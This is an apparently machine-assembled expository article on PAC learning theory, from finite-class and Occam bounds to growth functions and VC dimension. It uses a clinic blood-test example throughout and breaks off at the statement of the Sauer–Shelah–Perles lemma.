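# PAC and PAC-Bayes Bounds for Continuous Parameter Spaces: VC Dimension and Pseudo-Dimension as the Logarithm of a Hypothesis Count

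## What is a learner promised in the PAC framework?

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical theory of learning from examples. A program receives a limited number of cases with the right answers, chooses a rule, and then applies it to new cases. The theory's main results are generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on how often the rule will be wrong on new cases. These limits depend on the number of examples and on how rich a set of rules the program could choose from. When the set is finite, the logarithm of the number of rules measures its richness. Most rules in practical use have parameters that vary continuously, so their number is infinite. VC dimension then replaces the logarithm for yes/no rules, and pseudo-dimension replaces it for rules that output real numbers. PAC-Bayes, a later branch of the theory, uses probability distributions over rules instead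 of a count.

### Examples, errors and hypotheses

Suppose a clinic wants to diagnose a disease from one blood reading. It has the records of m past patients. Each record, or example, is a pair (x, y), where x is the reading and the label y is 1 if the patient turned out to have the disease and 0 if not. The clinic will choose a cut-off θ and diagnose everyone whose reading is θ or higher. Each value of θ gives one prediction rule, or hypothesis, h. The set of all these cut-off rules is the hypothesis class H.

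In the standard set-up, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, lay out for students, the patients are independent draws from a single probability distribution D, and the learner knows nothing about D except what the sample reveals. Future patients come from the same D. Skalse (2023), in *VC Theory Overview*, spells out what this second assumption buys: a kind of case that is rare in training must also be rare in use, so a rule that handles it badly loses little. (Real data often break both assumptions.)

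A loss function scores each prediction, here 0 for a correct diagnosis and 1 for a wrong one. The true error of a hypothesis, L(h), is its expected loss on a new patient drawn from D. With this loss, it equals the probability of a wrong diagnosis. The training error, L̂(h), is the average loss on the m records. The clinic wants a low L(h) but can compute only L̂(h), so it picks the cut-off that makes the fewest mistakes on the records, a method called empirical risk minimisation.

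A rule that fits the training data perfectly can still fail on new cases. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the example of a rule that memorises the data, returning the recorded label for any case in it and 0 for everything else. At the clinic, if readings are fine enough that no two patients share one, this rule makes no mistakes on the records but labels every new patient healthy. A single cut-off cannot do this, because it cannot pick out individual patients. The learner must therefore commit to a class of rules before seeing the data. Roughgarden and Valiant (2024) point out in *Generalization* that without such a restriction, the labels of unseen cases "could be literally anything", and the sample carries no information about them.

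### Probably, approximately

*Understanding Machine Learning* calls a class H PAC learnable if there exist a learning algorithm and a function m(ε, δ) such that the algorithm, given at least m(ε, δ) independent examples, returns with probability at least 1 − δ a hypothesis whose true error is at most ε. The same algorithm and function must work for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, every distribution D over inputs, and every labelling that some hypothesis in H reproduces without error. The smallest such function is the sample complexity of the class.

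The two tolerances cover different problems. The clinic might happen to draw records in which nobody is ill, and no method could learn a cut-off from those. The failure probability δ, the "probably", allows for such unlucky samples. Even an ordinary sample leaves gaps. If no recorded patient had a reading between 5.0 and 5.1, the learner cannot tell where in that interval the disease begins. The error tolerance ε, the "approximately", allows for mistakes in regions like this, where few patients' readings fall. The learner therefore only has to find a rule that seldom disagrees with the true one.

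For the blood test the whole argument fits in a few lines. Assume that some true cut-off θ* separates the sick from the healthy perfectly, and let the clinic set its own cut-off at the lowest reading among the sick patients in its records (or out of reach, if none of them is sick). This rule never diagnoses a healthy person. It errs only on sick patients whose readings lie between θ* and the chosen cut-off. Now mark off the band of readings just above θ* that holds a share ε of all patients. If even one recorded patient falls in the band, the chosen cut-off lies inside it too, and the true error is at most ε. The chance that all m patients miss the band is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives

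m = ln(1/δ) / ε.

With ε and δ both at 0.05, 60 patients are enough. Making δ fifty times smaller, at 0.001, raises the number only to 139, while making ε just five times smaller, at 0.01, raises it to 300. *Understanding Machine Learning* sets the matching problem for concentric circles in the plane as an exercise, with the same answer. There are infinitely many cut-offs, so the proof does not rely on a finite count. But it does rely on the geometry of a line, and inventing a new proof for every class would be tedious.

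The quantity 1 − δ is the share of possible samples on which the method succeeds. The definition assigns no probabilities to hypotheses, so 1 − δ is not the probability that the clinic's current cut-off is a good one.

The guarantee also makes no assumption about the distribution D. The learner chooses the hypothesis class and can easily check the number of examples, so the guarantee applies to any problem. The drawback, as Sutherland (2025) notes in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, is that a sample size that works for every distribution must work for the worst one, so someone who knows more about D may be able to prove a better bound.

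### When no hypothesis is perfect

The proof for the blood test assumed a flawless cut-off. Theorists call this the realizable case, and in medicine it is close to fantasy. Two people with identical readings can differ in whether they are ill, and then every cut-off makes mistakes. Agnostic PAC learning drops the assumption. The distribution D now covers readings and labels jointly, and the promise becomes relative: with probability at least 1 − δ,

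L(h) ≤ (the lowest true error of any hypothesis in H) + ε.

Sutherland explains that the learner is called agnostic because the definition applies whether or not a perfect hypothesis exists. If the best possible cut-off misdiagnoses 12% of patients, an agnostic learner with ε = 0.05 is promised an error rate of 17% or less, which may be useless to the clinic. The clinic would then need a different class of hypotheses, perhaps rules that combine several readings, but a richer class generally needs more examples.

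### One hypothesis, fixed in advance

Everything now turns on how far training error can stray from true error. The easiest case is a clinic that does no learning. It takes a cut-off from an old manual and uses its records only to see how well that cut-off performs. For each patient the loss is 0 or 1, the losses are independent, and each has expected value L(h). The training error is their average. Hoeffding (1994), in *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables*, a reprint of a 1963 paper, bounded the chance that such an average lands far from its mean. For losses between 0 and 1,

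P( |L̂(h) − L(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²).

The route to this formula matters later, because PAC-Bayes proofs reuse it. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, sets it out. Take any t > 0 and consider the exponential of tm(L(h) − L̂(h)). Hoeffding's lemma caps the expected value of this quantity at exp(mt²/8). Markov's inequality (a non-negative variable exceeds a level with probability at most its mean divided by that level) then gives

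P( L(h) − L̂(h) > ε ) ≤ exp(mt²/8 − tmε).

The right-hand side is smallest at t = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2mε²). The same argument applies to errors in the other direction, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

Solving for ε shows that the gap is at most √(ln(2/δ) / (2m)) with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 patients and δ = 0.05, this bound is 4.3 percentage points. Using a hundred times as many examples makes the bound ten times smaller.

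A linear classifier with p = 1,000 coefficients is a much larger rule. It multiplies each of 1,000 input features by its coefficient, adds the products, and answers yes if the sum is at least zero. If someone chose all the coefficients before looking at m = 100,000 examples, the training error would lie within 0.43 percentage points of the true error, again with δ = 0.05, regardless of the number of coefficients.

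### A hypothesis chosen because it fits

Abu-Mostafa (2012), in *Is Learning Feasible?*, calls this verification rather than learning, and uses coins to show the difference. A fair coin tossed ten times comes up all heads about 0.1% of the time (one in 1,024). If you toss 1,000 fair coins ten times each, the expected number that come up all heads is 0.98, and the chance that at least one does is about 62% (Abu-Mostafa's slide rounds it to 63%). A coin that comes up all heads in this experiment is still fair, so its next toss is as likely to be tails as heads.

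Suppose a laboratory measures 1,000 blood markers in ten patients, and none of the markers is connected with the disease, so each marker's prediction for each patient is right or wrong like the toss of a fair coin. More likely than not, some marker predicts all ten correctly. Its training error is 0, but its true error is 50%. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a perfect score at 0.7% for any one marker named beforehand, but that bound does not apply to a marker chosen because it did best on these patients.

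The proof fails where it applies Hoeffding's inequality, which needs independent losses, each with expected value L(h). Once the laboratory has used all ten patients to select the marker, whether the selected marker errs on the third patient also depends on the other nine. Its expected loss on that patient is also lower than its true error, because the laboratory picked it for doing well there. Alquier makes the same point about empirical risk minimisation in general, because the bound holds for a parameter fixed beforehand, whereas the minimiser is a function of the data.

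One solution is to test the chosen rule on patients whose records were not used to choose it. The rule is fixed with respect to those patients, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again. Practitioners do this routinely, but it leaves less data for learning. It also gives a guarantee only after learning is over, so the clinic cannot use it to work out beforehand how many records it needs to fit a rule safely.

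The other way out is to demand more of the sample. Hoeffding's inequality shows that, for each hypothesis, most samples are representative. But the unlucky samples can differ from one hypothesis to the next, and a learner that searches the class will find the hypothesis for which its own sample is unlucky. What it needs is a sample that is representative for all of H at once. This is uniform convergence. Suppose that training error lies within ε/2 of true error for every hypothesis in the class, and let ĥ be the one with the lowest training error. Then for any other h in H,

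L(ĥ) ≤ L̂(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ L̂(h) + ε/2 ≤ L(h) + ε.

The outer steps use uniform convergence, and the middle one holds because ĥ has the lowest training error. The result is the agnostic promise. For a finite class, covering all hypotheses at once brings the logarithm of their number into the bound. The classes of cut-offs and linear classifiers are infinite, so it is less obvious that a finite term can take its place.

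### Parameters are not functions

Measuring the size of an infinite class requires first defining its members, which are functions. A learning algorithm adjusts parameters, but the error depends only on the function those parameters produce. Doubling all 1,000 coefficients of the linear classifier leaves the sign of every sum unchanged, so the classifier gives the same answers. The same is true for any positive factor, so a whole ray of points in parameter space represents a single hypothesis.

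Neural networks have far more of this redundancy. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues transformations that change a network's weights but not the function it computes. One is swapping two hidden units along with their incoming and outgoing weights. Another, in a layer with tanh activation, is flipping the sign of all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. In a layer of ten tanh units, these two operations alone turn a typical setting into 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, settings that compute the same function. ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and set negative ones to zero, allow a continuum of equivalent settings, because one can multiply a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. Settings that compute the same function can still differ in the activity of their hidden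 units, and *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) studies this variation. But they make the same prediction on every input, so they have the same training error and the same true error.

Uniform convergence over the functions is therefore enough for a learner, and the size of the parameter space can make learning look harder than it is. The parameter space still matters in PAC-Bayes, where the distributions are usually over parameters.

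### Where the theory came from

The uniform law came first and was developed in Moscow. *In hindsight* (Bottou, 2013) traces it to a three-page 1968 announcement, which already described such a law as necessary for constructing learning algorithms. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) published the full proofs in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*. They start from Bernoulli's theorem, that the frequency of a single event approaches its probability, and ask when this happens for all events in a class simultaneously. Their first example is the class of rays x ≤ a on a line, which are the blood test's cut-offs with the direction reversed.

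In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Leslie Valiant (1984) approached learning from the theory of computation, asking which classes of concepts a machine could acquire, without explicit programming, in a feasible number of steps. The concepts were Boolean formulas, and the examples came from an arbitrary distribution. A single parameter governed both the chance of failure and the size of the error, though Valiant remarked that two would be more precise. The definition also required the algorithm to finish in polynomial time. Many later treatments, including *Understanding Machine Learning*, drop this requirement and consider only how many examples are necessary. The same book credits David Haussler (1992) with the agnostic version.

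Aaronson, in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 15*, describes the key move in Valiant's model as replacing the Bayesian's prior, a probability distribution over hypotheses, with a class of concepts that have no probabilities attached. PAC-Bayes brought the prior back, beginning with a 1997 paper by John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson that gave a PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator. McAllester (1998), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, then proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds. The prior can encode a guess about which hypotheses will do well, but the guarantee holds for any distribution of independent examples, even if the guess is wrong. In the journal version, McAllester (1999) offered the theorems as an alternative to VC dimension for concepts with parameters.

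## Why does a finite class cost only the logarithm of its size?

The laboratory that tested 1,000 useless blood markers on ten patients could have made a lucky perfect score improbable by adding a few more patients. Each marker is right half the time, so every additional patient halves the expected number of markers with a perfect score. With 15 patients, that number is 1,000/2¹⁵, or about 0.03. A laboratory with a million markers, a thousand times as many, would need 25 patients to bring it equally low, which is only ten more.

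### The proof when some hypothesis is perfect

Suppose H is finite and some hypothesis in it has zero true error. The learner returns any hypothesis that makes no mistakes on the m examples. Call a hypothesis bad if its true error exceeds ε. The learner can fail only if a bad hypothesis gets every example right.

A bad hypothesis fixed before the data arrive gets a random example right with probability less than 1 − ε. The examples are independent, so it gets all m right with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).

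Next comes the union bound, which says that the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so

P(some bad hypothesis survives m examples) ≤ |H| e^(−εm).

The right-hand side is at most δ when

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The sum covers every bad hypothesis the learner could have picked, so the bound holds even though the learner looked at the data before picking. The clinic in the blood-test proof needed ln(1/δ)/ε examples, and having a class to choose from adds ln|H|/ε. Equivalently, each hypothesis must now meet a stricter failure probability, δ/|H|. The number of examples needed grows only logarithmically as the allowed failure probability shrinks, so it also grows only logarithmically with the size of the class.

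The union bound holds whether or not the events are independent, but how loose it is depends on how they overlap. If the 1,000 markers err independently of one another, the bound on the chance that at least one is right about all 15 patients is 3.05%, and the true chance is 3.01%. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, proves that nobody can improve the general bound of this type without extra information. Overlap between hypotheses is one kind of extra information, and it becomes important once parameters are continuous.

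### 3.5 billion rules, 532 patients

Suppose the clinic now records 20 yes/no findings for each patient and looks for a rule such as "fever and no cough". Logicians call this a conjunction. A conjunction can require each finding to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, which makes 3²⁰ rules. One more rule, which always answers no, covers all the self-contradictory conjunctions. The class therefore has 3²⁰ + 1 members, about 3.5 billion, and ln|H| is about 21.97. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01,

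m ≥ (21.97 + 4.61) / 0.05 ≈ 532.

The findings can combine in over a million ways, but the clinic needs records of only 532 patients. Doubling the findings to 40 raises the number of rules to about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ but requires records of only about 440 more patients.

The clinic also has to find a rule that fits, which is easy here. In the algorithm that *Understanding Machine Learning* describes, the learner starts with every possible requirement, including contradictory pairs, then goes through the sick patients and deletes each requirement that a patient fails to meet. If some conjunction fits all the records, the resulting rule does too. The running time is proportional to the number of patients times the number of findings.

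For other classes, the search is infeasible even though the sample size is modest. There are fewer than 2^10,000 computer programs shorter than 10,000 bits. With the same ε and δ, about 139,000 examples are enough to learn this class, but the number of programs to try has more than 3,000 digits. The bounds apply only to the number of examples, not to computing time.

### The proof when no hypothesis is perfect

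In the agnostic case the learner cannot discard every hypothesis that errs, so it needs uniform convergence. Hoeffding's inequality limits the failure probability for one fixed hypothesis to 2 exp(−2mε²), and the union bound again multiplies this by |H|. Setting 2|H| exp(−2mε²) equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in H satisfies

|L̂(h) − L(h)| ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

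Empirical risk minimisation needs a gap of at most ε/2 to come within ε of the best hypothesis, so 2(ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/ε² examples are enough. For conjunctions of 20 findings, with ε and δ as before, this comes to 21,817 patients, about forty times as many as in the realizable case.

Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, slightly reduces the required sample size. Any hypothesis in H can mislead the learner by looking better on the sample than it is, so the proof must bound the probability of this for every hypothesis. Looking worse than it is matters only for the best hypothesis, because the learner might then pass over it. The proof therefore adds up the probabilities of |H| + 1 events instead of 2|H|, and the clinic needs 555 fewer patients.

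The agnostic bound requires more examples mostly because it shrinks more slowly as m grows. In the realizable bound the error shrinks like 1/m, so halving ε doubles the number of examples needed. In the agnostic bound the gap shrinks like 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many.

Langford traces the difference to the variance of the binomial distribution, which describes how many mistakes a fixed hypothesis makes on the sample. If the true error is L, the training error has standard deviation √(L(1 − L)/m). For L near one half this is about 0.5/√m, so it takes 400 examples for the difference between a 45% and a 50% error rate to equal two standard deviations. But the variance shrinks as L approaches zero. In the realizable case, a single mistake eliminates a hypothesis, and a rule that errs 5% of the time takes 20 examples on average to make its first mistake.

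Real problems often fall in between, with a best hypothesis that errs rarely. Langford gives an intermediate bound for a single classifier. Applying the union bound to it and writing A for (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/m gives

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √(2 L̂(h) A) + 2A.

When the training error is zero, only 2A remains, and the bound shrinks as 1/m. As the training error grows, the square root becomes the larger term. With 10,000 patients and a conjunction that misdiagnoses 1% of them, this formula limits the gap to 1.3 percentage points, compared with 3.7 for the version based on Hoeffding's inequality.

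### Unequal shares

Both proofs give every hypothesis an equal share, δ/|H|, of the permitted failure probability. But the union bound works just as well with unequal shares. Before seeing the data, assign each hypothesis h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow h a failure probability of δP(h). The total is still at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H then satisfies

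L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

The bound for each hypothesis now contains ln(1/P(h)) instead of ln|H|. (The last term has 1/δ rather than 2/δ because this version bounds the error only from above.) If every hypothesis has weight 1/|H|, ln(1/P(h)) equals ln|H|. The same substitution works in the realizable bound.

A doctor at the clinic might expect the right conjunction to be short. The doctor can sort the conjunctions by how many findings they mention, from 0 to 20, and put the rule that always says no in its own group. Each of these 22 groups gets the same total weight, divided equally among its members. Exactly two findings appear in 760 of the conjunctions, so for each of these the logarithmic term in the bound is ln(22 × 760), or 9.7, instead of the 21.97 it was when all conjunctions had equal weight. If the learner finds one of them that fits the records, 287 patients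 are enough instead of 532. Conjunctions with 13 or 14 findings need the most patients, 560, which is only 28 more than under equal weights.

However, the learner benefits from the bet only if it finds a short rule. The deletion method keeps every requirement it can, so it returns the longest conjunction that fits. Kearns and Vazirani's textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* adds a second stage, which repeatedly picks the requirement that rules out the most remaining healthy patients and stops when none are left. If the true rule has k requirements, this stage finds a rule with at most about k ln m requirements.

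As with the prior in PAC-Bayes, the guarantee holds even if the weights assigned to the hypotheses are a wrong guess. Wilson (2025) points out in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the training procedure need not use the same weights as the bound, and that a mismatch only makes the bound loose.

With weights, the class can also be infinite, as long as its members can be listed. Giving the nth hypothesis a weight of 1/(n(n + 1)) makes the total exactly 1, and ln(1/weight) is only 27.6 for the millionth hypothesis. The learner can no longer fix one sample size in advance for the whole class, because hypotheses far down the list need more examples. *Understanding Machine Learning* calls this weaker guarantee nonuniform learnability.

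### Paying by the bit

A natural way to set the weights is to write each hypothesis as a string of bits. Suppose no hypothesis's string is the beginning of another's, and let |h| be the length of the string for h. If we toss a fair coin, recording heads as 1 and tails as 0, until the record matches one of the strings, the string for h comes up with probability 2^(−|h|). These probabilities cannot add to more than 1, so P(h) = 2^(−|h|) is a valid weight. The term ln(1/P(h)) in the bound is then |h| ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit.

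Identifying one member of a finite class takes about log₂|H| bits, which is why *Theory of Deep Learning*, a set of Princeton lecture notes, treats the logarithm as the effective measure of complexity. In their textbook chapter *Machine Learning*, Blum, Hopcroft and Kannan give the rule of thumb that a hypothesis has a true error of at most about 10% if it fits all the data and takes up at most a tenth as many bits as there are examples. They explain that there are few short hypotheses, so one with a high true error is unlikely to fit all the data by chance.

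When no short rule fits the data perfectly, the bound lets us weigh a rule's length against its training error. Suppose that, with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a 100-bit rule has a training error of 12% and a 2,000-bit rule has one of 8%. The bound on the true error is 18% for the short rule and 34% for the long one, so a cautious learner chooses the short one. With a million examples, the bounds fall to 12.6% and 10.6%, and the long rule becomes the better choice.

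In *Occam's razor* (1987), Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues turned this idea into a way of designing algorithms. They proved that a method which quickly finds a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with any set of observations is also a polynomial-time learner in Valiant's sense. Kearns and Vazirani's version of the theorem relaxes the requirement on length, which may grow with the number of examples m, but no faster than m^β for some β below 1. The memorising rule doesn't meet this condition, because the length of its table of training data is proportional to m. As β approaches 1, the number of examples the theorem requires grows without limit.

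Board and Pitt proved a partial converse. They showed how to turn an efficient PAC learner into such a compressing algorithm, for classes in which one can always patch a hypothesis with a finite list of exceptions. The compressed length in their construction depended on δ, and *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (2023) removes that dependence.

The choice of language is arbitrary. Someone could design one that gives a contorted rule a three-bit name, and that rule would then have a small complexity penalty in the bound. But the language must be fixed before seeing the data, since otherwise the learner could give the shortest name to whichever rule happened to fit. The bound holds whether or not short descriptions are more likely to be true, and researchers have used it with compressed file sizes to obtain guarantees for language models.

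### Rounding continuous parameters

Even with unequal weights, at most countably many hypotheses in a class with continuous parameters can have positive weight. For every other hypothesis, the ln(1/weight) term in the bound is infinite. PAC-Bayes avoids this by bounding the average error over a distribution of hypotheses instead of the error of a single one.

A cruder solution is to use the fact that computers store parameters with finite precision. A 32-bit parameter has at most 2³² possible values, so a rule with p parameters has at most 2^(32p) settings. The class is therefore finite, and ln|H| is at most 32p ln 2, or about 22.2p. Zhang (2019), in *The PAC learning model*, points out how much the logarithm helps here, since the number of settings is exponential in p but its logarithm is only proportional to p.

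For the linear classifier with p = 1,000 and m = 100,000, ln|H| is about 22,181. With δ = 0.05 the gap between training error and true error is at most

√( (22,181 + 3.7) / 200,000 ) ≈ 0.33.

This guarantee holds for the classifier that the computer actually stores, whatever the data distribution, but it is weak. At a training error of 10%, it allows a true error as high as 43%, and at any training error above 17%, it allows one worse than a coin toss. With the same data and about 9,000 parameters, the bound on the gap reaches 1 and is vacuous. Sutherland considers an image-recognition network that takes up 100 megabytes. The bound requires about 28 billion examples to guarantee even a 50% chance of coming within 20 percentage points of the best such network.

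The blood test shows how much of this is waste. By the geometric proof, 60 patients were enough when ε and δ were both 0.05. Counting the cut-offs that fit in 32 bits raises the number to 504, and 64 bits raises it to 948, though the clinic's problem is the same. The linear classifier's bound also grows without limit as precision increases, from 0.24 at 16 bits per parameter to 0.33 at 32 and 0.47 at 64. Yet going from 32 bits to 64 changes hardly any of its predictions.

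The problem comes from the union bound, which adds the probabilities that each hypothesis looks too good as if this happened on different samples. That was nearly exact for the independent markers. But two cut-offs that differ only in the seventh decimal place disagree only about patients whose readings fall between them, and the sample may contain no such patient. Any sample that makes one cut-off look too good will almost certainly do the same for the other, so for billions of neighbouring cut-offs the union bound counts almost the same event billions of times. *PAC Learning; Infinite H* (Sutherland, 2024) fixes this for smooth losses by letting one hypothesis stand for all those close to it.

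Because the bound depends on precision, a learner can lower it by rounding the parameters. If it fixes the precision in advance at 8 bits per parameter, the bound on the linear classifier's gap falls to 0.17. Rounding is worthwhile if the rounded classifier fits the data nearly as well, but the guarantee still depends on a number format.

The bound also depends on how the class is parameterized. Ng, in *CS229 Lecture notes*, replaces each coefficient of a linear classifier with a difference of two squares, u² − v². Every real number is such a difference, so the class of rules is unchanged, but it now has twice as many parameters. The running example's bound at 32 bits rises from 0.33 to 0.47. Ng still considers it roughly correct that, for most classes with a sensible choice of parameters, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to p. The factor of 22.2 comes only from storing each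 parameter in 32 bits.

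## What replaces the number of hypotheses when parameters are continuous?

Most of the hypotheses counted after rounding the parameters give the same answers on the data as others in the count. Suppose the clinic has records of ten patients, all with different readings. The readings divide the line into 11 stretches, and moving the cut-off within one stretch changes nobody's diagnosis. The infinitely many possible cut-offs therefore produce only 11 different sets of diagnoses for these patients. Bloch (2020), in *Introduction to VC dimension*, makes the same observation about straight lines that separate points in a plane, and uses it to justify counting distinct labellings instead of hypotheses. A labelling is the list of answers, 1 or 0, that a hypothesis gives on a particular set of points. A set of m points has at most 2^m labellings, however many hypotheses the class contains.

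### Counting labellings

The number of labellings a class can produce depends on where the points lie. For instance, if two patients have the same reading, every cut-off gives them the same label. The growth function Π(m) is the largest number of distinct labellings that the class can produce on any m points. Since this is a maximum over all placements of the points, it does not depend on the distribution D.

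For cut-offs, Π(m) = m + 1. Suppose instead that the clinic diagnoses everyone whose reading lies between two limits. The m readings divide the line into m + 1 gaps, and each of the m(m + 1)/2 ways to put the limits in two different gaps gives a different labelling in which at least one patient is diagnosed. Putting both limits in the same gap adds one more labelling, in which nobody is diagnosed, so for intervals Π(m) = m(m + 1)/2 + 1. For 1,000 patients, cut-offs produce 1,001 labellings and intervals produce 500,501.

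With two blood readings per patient, the clinic can plot the patients as points in a plane, draw a straight line, and diagnose everyone on one side. Assume that no three points lie on a line, and add the points one at a time. A single point has two labellings. When a new point joins m old ones, every old labelling survives with at least one answer for the new point. It survives with both answers if a line that produces it can pass through the new point, since a tiny shift then puts that point on either side. To count these cases, rotate a line through the new point by a full turn. The line sweeps across each old point twice and changes one answer each time, so it produces 2m labellings of the old points. The new point therefore adds 2m to the total, and for m points the count is

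2 + 2(1 + 2 + … + (m − 1)) = m² − m + 2.

This gives 8 labellings for three points, 14 for four and 999,002 for 1,000. The number of conceivable labellings of 1,000 points is 2^1000, which has 302 digits.

Thomas Cover published the general formula in 1965, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives it by the same step of adding one point. If a linear classifier has N coefficients and no separate offset, the number of ways it can label m points in general position is

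2 [ C(m − 1, 0) + C(m − 1, 1) + … + C(m − 1, N − 1) ],

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. General position means that any N or fewer of the points are linearly independent. Lines in the plane correspond to N = 3, because the line's offset acts as a third coefficient.

If each hypothesis answers yes inside some convex region of the plane and no outside it, the class can produce all 2^m labellings of m points on a circle, for every m. For any subset of the points, the polygon with that subset as its corners contains those points and none of the others.

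### A second sample that nobody collects

We can't simply substitute Π(m) for |H| in the union bound. Two cut-offs that agree on every patient in the sample have the same training error but can have different true errors, so there are still infinitely many gaps between training error and true error to control. The union bound also requires a list fixed in advance, but the list of labellings depends on which patients the clinic drew.

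Vapnik and Chervonenkis found a way to avoid both problems. This version of their argument follows *The Fundamental Theorem of PAC Learning* (Shafer, 2021). It uses a hypothetical second sample of m records from the same distribution, which textbooks call a ghost sample because it appears only in the proof. L̂′(h) denotes the error rate of h on this second sample.

The ghost sample first takes the place of the true error. Suppose the real sample is misleading about some hypothesis h, so that L̂(h) and L(h) differ by more than ε. The ghost sample is independent of the real one, so for the ghost sample h is a hypothesis fixed in advance. As long as m is at least 2/ε², the chance that L̂′(h) lies within ε/2 of L(h) is at least one half. The two error rates L̂(h) and L̂′(h) then differ by at least ε/2. It follows that

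P( some h has |L̂(h) − L(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2 P( some h has |L̂(h) − L̂′(h)| ≥ ε/2 ).

The right-hand side involves only error rates on 2m records.

Next, the proof replaces the unknown distribution with coin tosses. We arrange the records in m pairs, each with one record from the real sample and one from the ghost sample. We then toss a fair coin for each pair and swap the two records if it lands heads. All the records are independent draws from D, so swapping does not change the probabilities. We can therefore draw the 2m records first, hold them fixed, and treat the coins as the only source of chance.

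For a fixed hypothesis h, a pair contributes nothing to L̂(h) − L̂′(h) if h is right about both records or wrong about both. If h is wrong about exactly one, the pair contributes 1/m or −1/m with equal probability. The difference is therefore an average of m independent, mean-zero terms between −1 and 1, whatever D is. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this average is at least ε/2 in absolute value is at most 2 exp(−mε²/8).

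Now the union bound works. With the 2m records held fixed, two hypotheses that label them identically show the same difference however the coins fall. There are at most Π(2m) labellings, so the chance that any hypothesis shows a difference of ε/2 or more is at most Π(2m) · 2 exp(−mε²/8). This is true of every possible set of 2m records, so it is also true on average over them. Including the factor of 2 from the first step gives the VC inequality:

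P( some h in H has |L̂(h) − L(h)| > ε ) ≤ 4 Π(2m) exp(−mε²/8).

(For m below 2/ε² the right-hand side is greater than 1, so the inequality holds anyway.)

Vapnik and Chervonenkis averaged over all (2m)! reorderings of the records instead of swapping within pairs. The number of mistakes in the first half then follows a hypergeometric distribution. They left out the calculation that bounds its tail, calling it simple but long. Swapping within pairs avoids that calculation because the terms are independent.

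For a finite class, the corresponding bound was 2|H| exp(−2mε²). The growth function has replaced the number of hypotheses, but the exponent is sixteen times smaller. One factor of four arises because the proof uses a difference of ε/2 instead of ε, and the exponent depends on the square of this difference. The other arises because each term in the average ranges over an interval of length 2 instead of 1.

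The inequality is useful only if Π grows slowly enough. If Π(2m) is a polynomial in m, the exponential factor eventually shrinks faster than Π(2m) grows, and the bound tends to zero. If the class can produce all 2^(2m) labellings, as convex regions can, the bound exceeds 1 for every sample size.

### VC dimension

We can rarely calculate the growth function exactly, but we can bound it using a single number, the VC dimension. A class shatters a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets. To prove that d is at least k, we need to find only one set of k points that the class shatters, but to prove that d is at most k, we must show that the class shatters no set of k + 1 points.

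The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* works through several standard examples. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues give others in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, the 1989 paper that brought the VC dimension into Valiant's model.

| Class | VC dimension | What the class cannot do with one more point |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs on a line | 1 | Say yes to the lower of two points and no to the higher |
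| Intervals on a line | 2 | Say yes, no, yes to three points in order |
| Unions of up to s intervals | 2s | Alternate between yes and no on 2s + 1 points, starting with yes |
| Half-planes | 3 | Separate two opposite corners of a quadrilateral from the other two, or a triangle's corners from a point inside it |
| Upright rectangles in the plane | 4 | Say yes to the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points but no to a fifth |
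| Convex regions in the plane | infinite | (It shatters any number of points on a circle) |

A class needs to shatter only one set of points of a given size, not every set. Half-planes can produce only six of the eight labellings of three points on a line, but they can produce all eight for the corners of a triangle, so their VC dimension is still 3.

The linear classifier with 1,000 coefficients has VC dimension 1,000. The dimension is at least 1,000 because we can choose 1,000 inputs that each have a different feature equal to 1 and all the others equal to 0. Setting each coefficient to 1 or −1 then produces every possible labelling. The dimension is at most 1,000 because the classifier cannot produce every labelling of 1,001 inputs. Any 1,001 inputs with 1,000 features are linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of them is zero even though the weights are not all zero. We can flip the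 signs of all the weights if necessary, so that at least one is negative. If the classifier could label the inputs with positive weights "yes" and those with negative weights "no", then multiplying each input's score by its weight and adding up would give a positive total. But the scores are linear in the inputs, so the total must be zero. A classifier with a separate offset has one more parameter, and its VC dimension is 1,001.

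### From a dimension to a count

By definition, a class of VC dimension d cannot produce all 2^(d+1) labellings of any d + 1 points. It must therefore miss at least one labelling of every group of d + 1 points in a larger set, and together these restrictions rule out almost all labellings when the set is large. Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024), in *Measuring “richness” in H*, work through an example with three points. If a class cannot shatter any pair of them, it can produce at most four of the eight labellings, which they show by elimination.

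The general result is the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma. For a class of VC dimension d,

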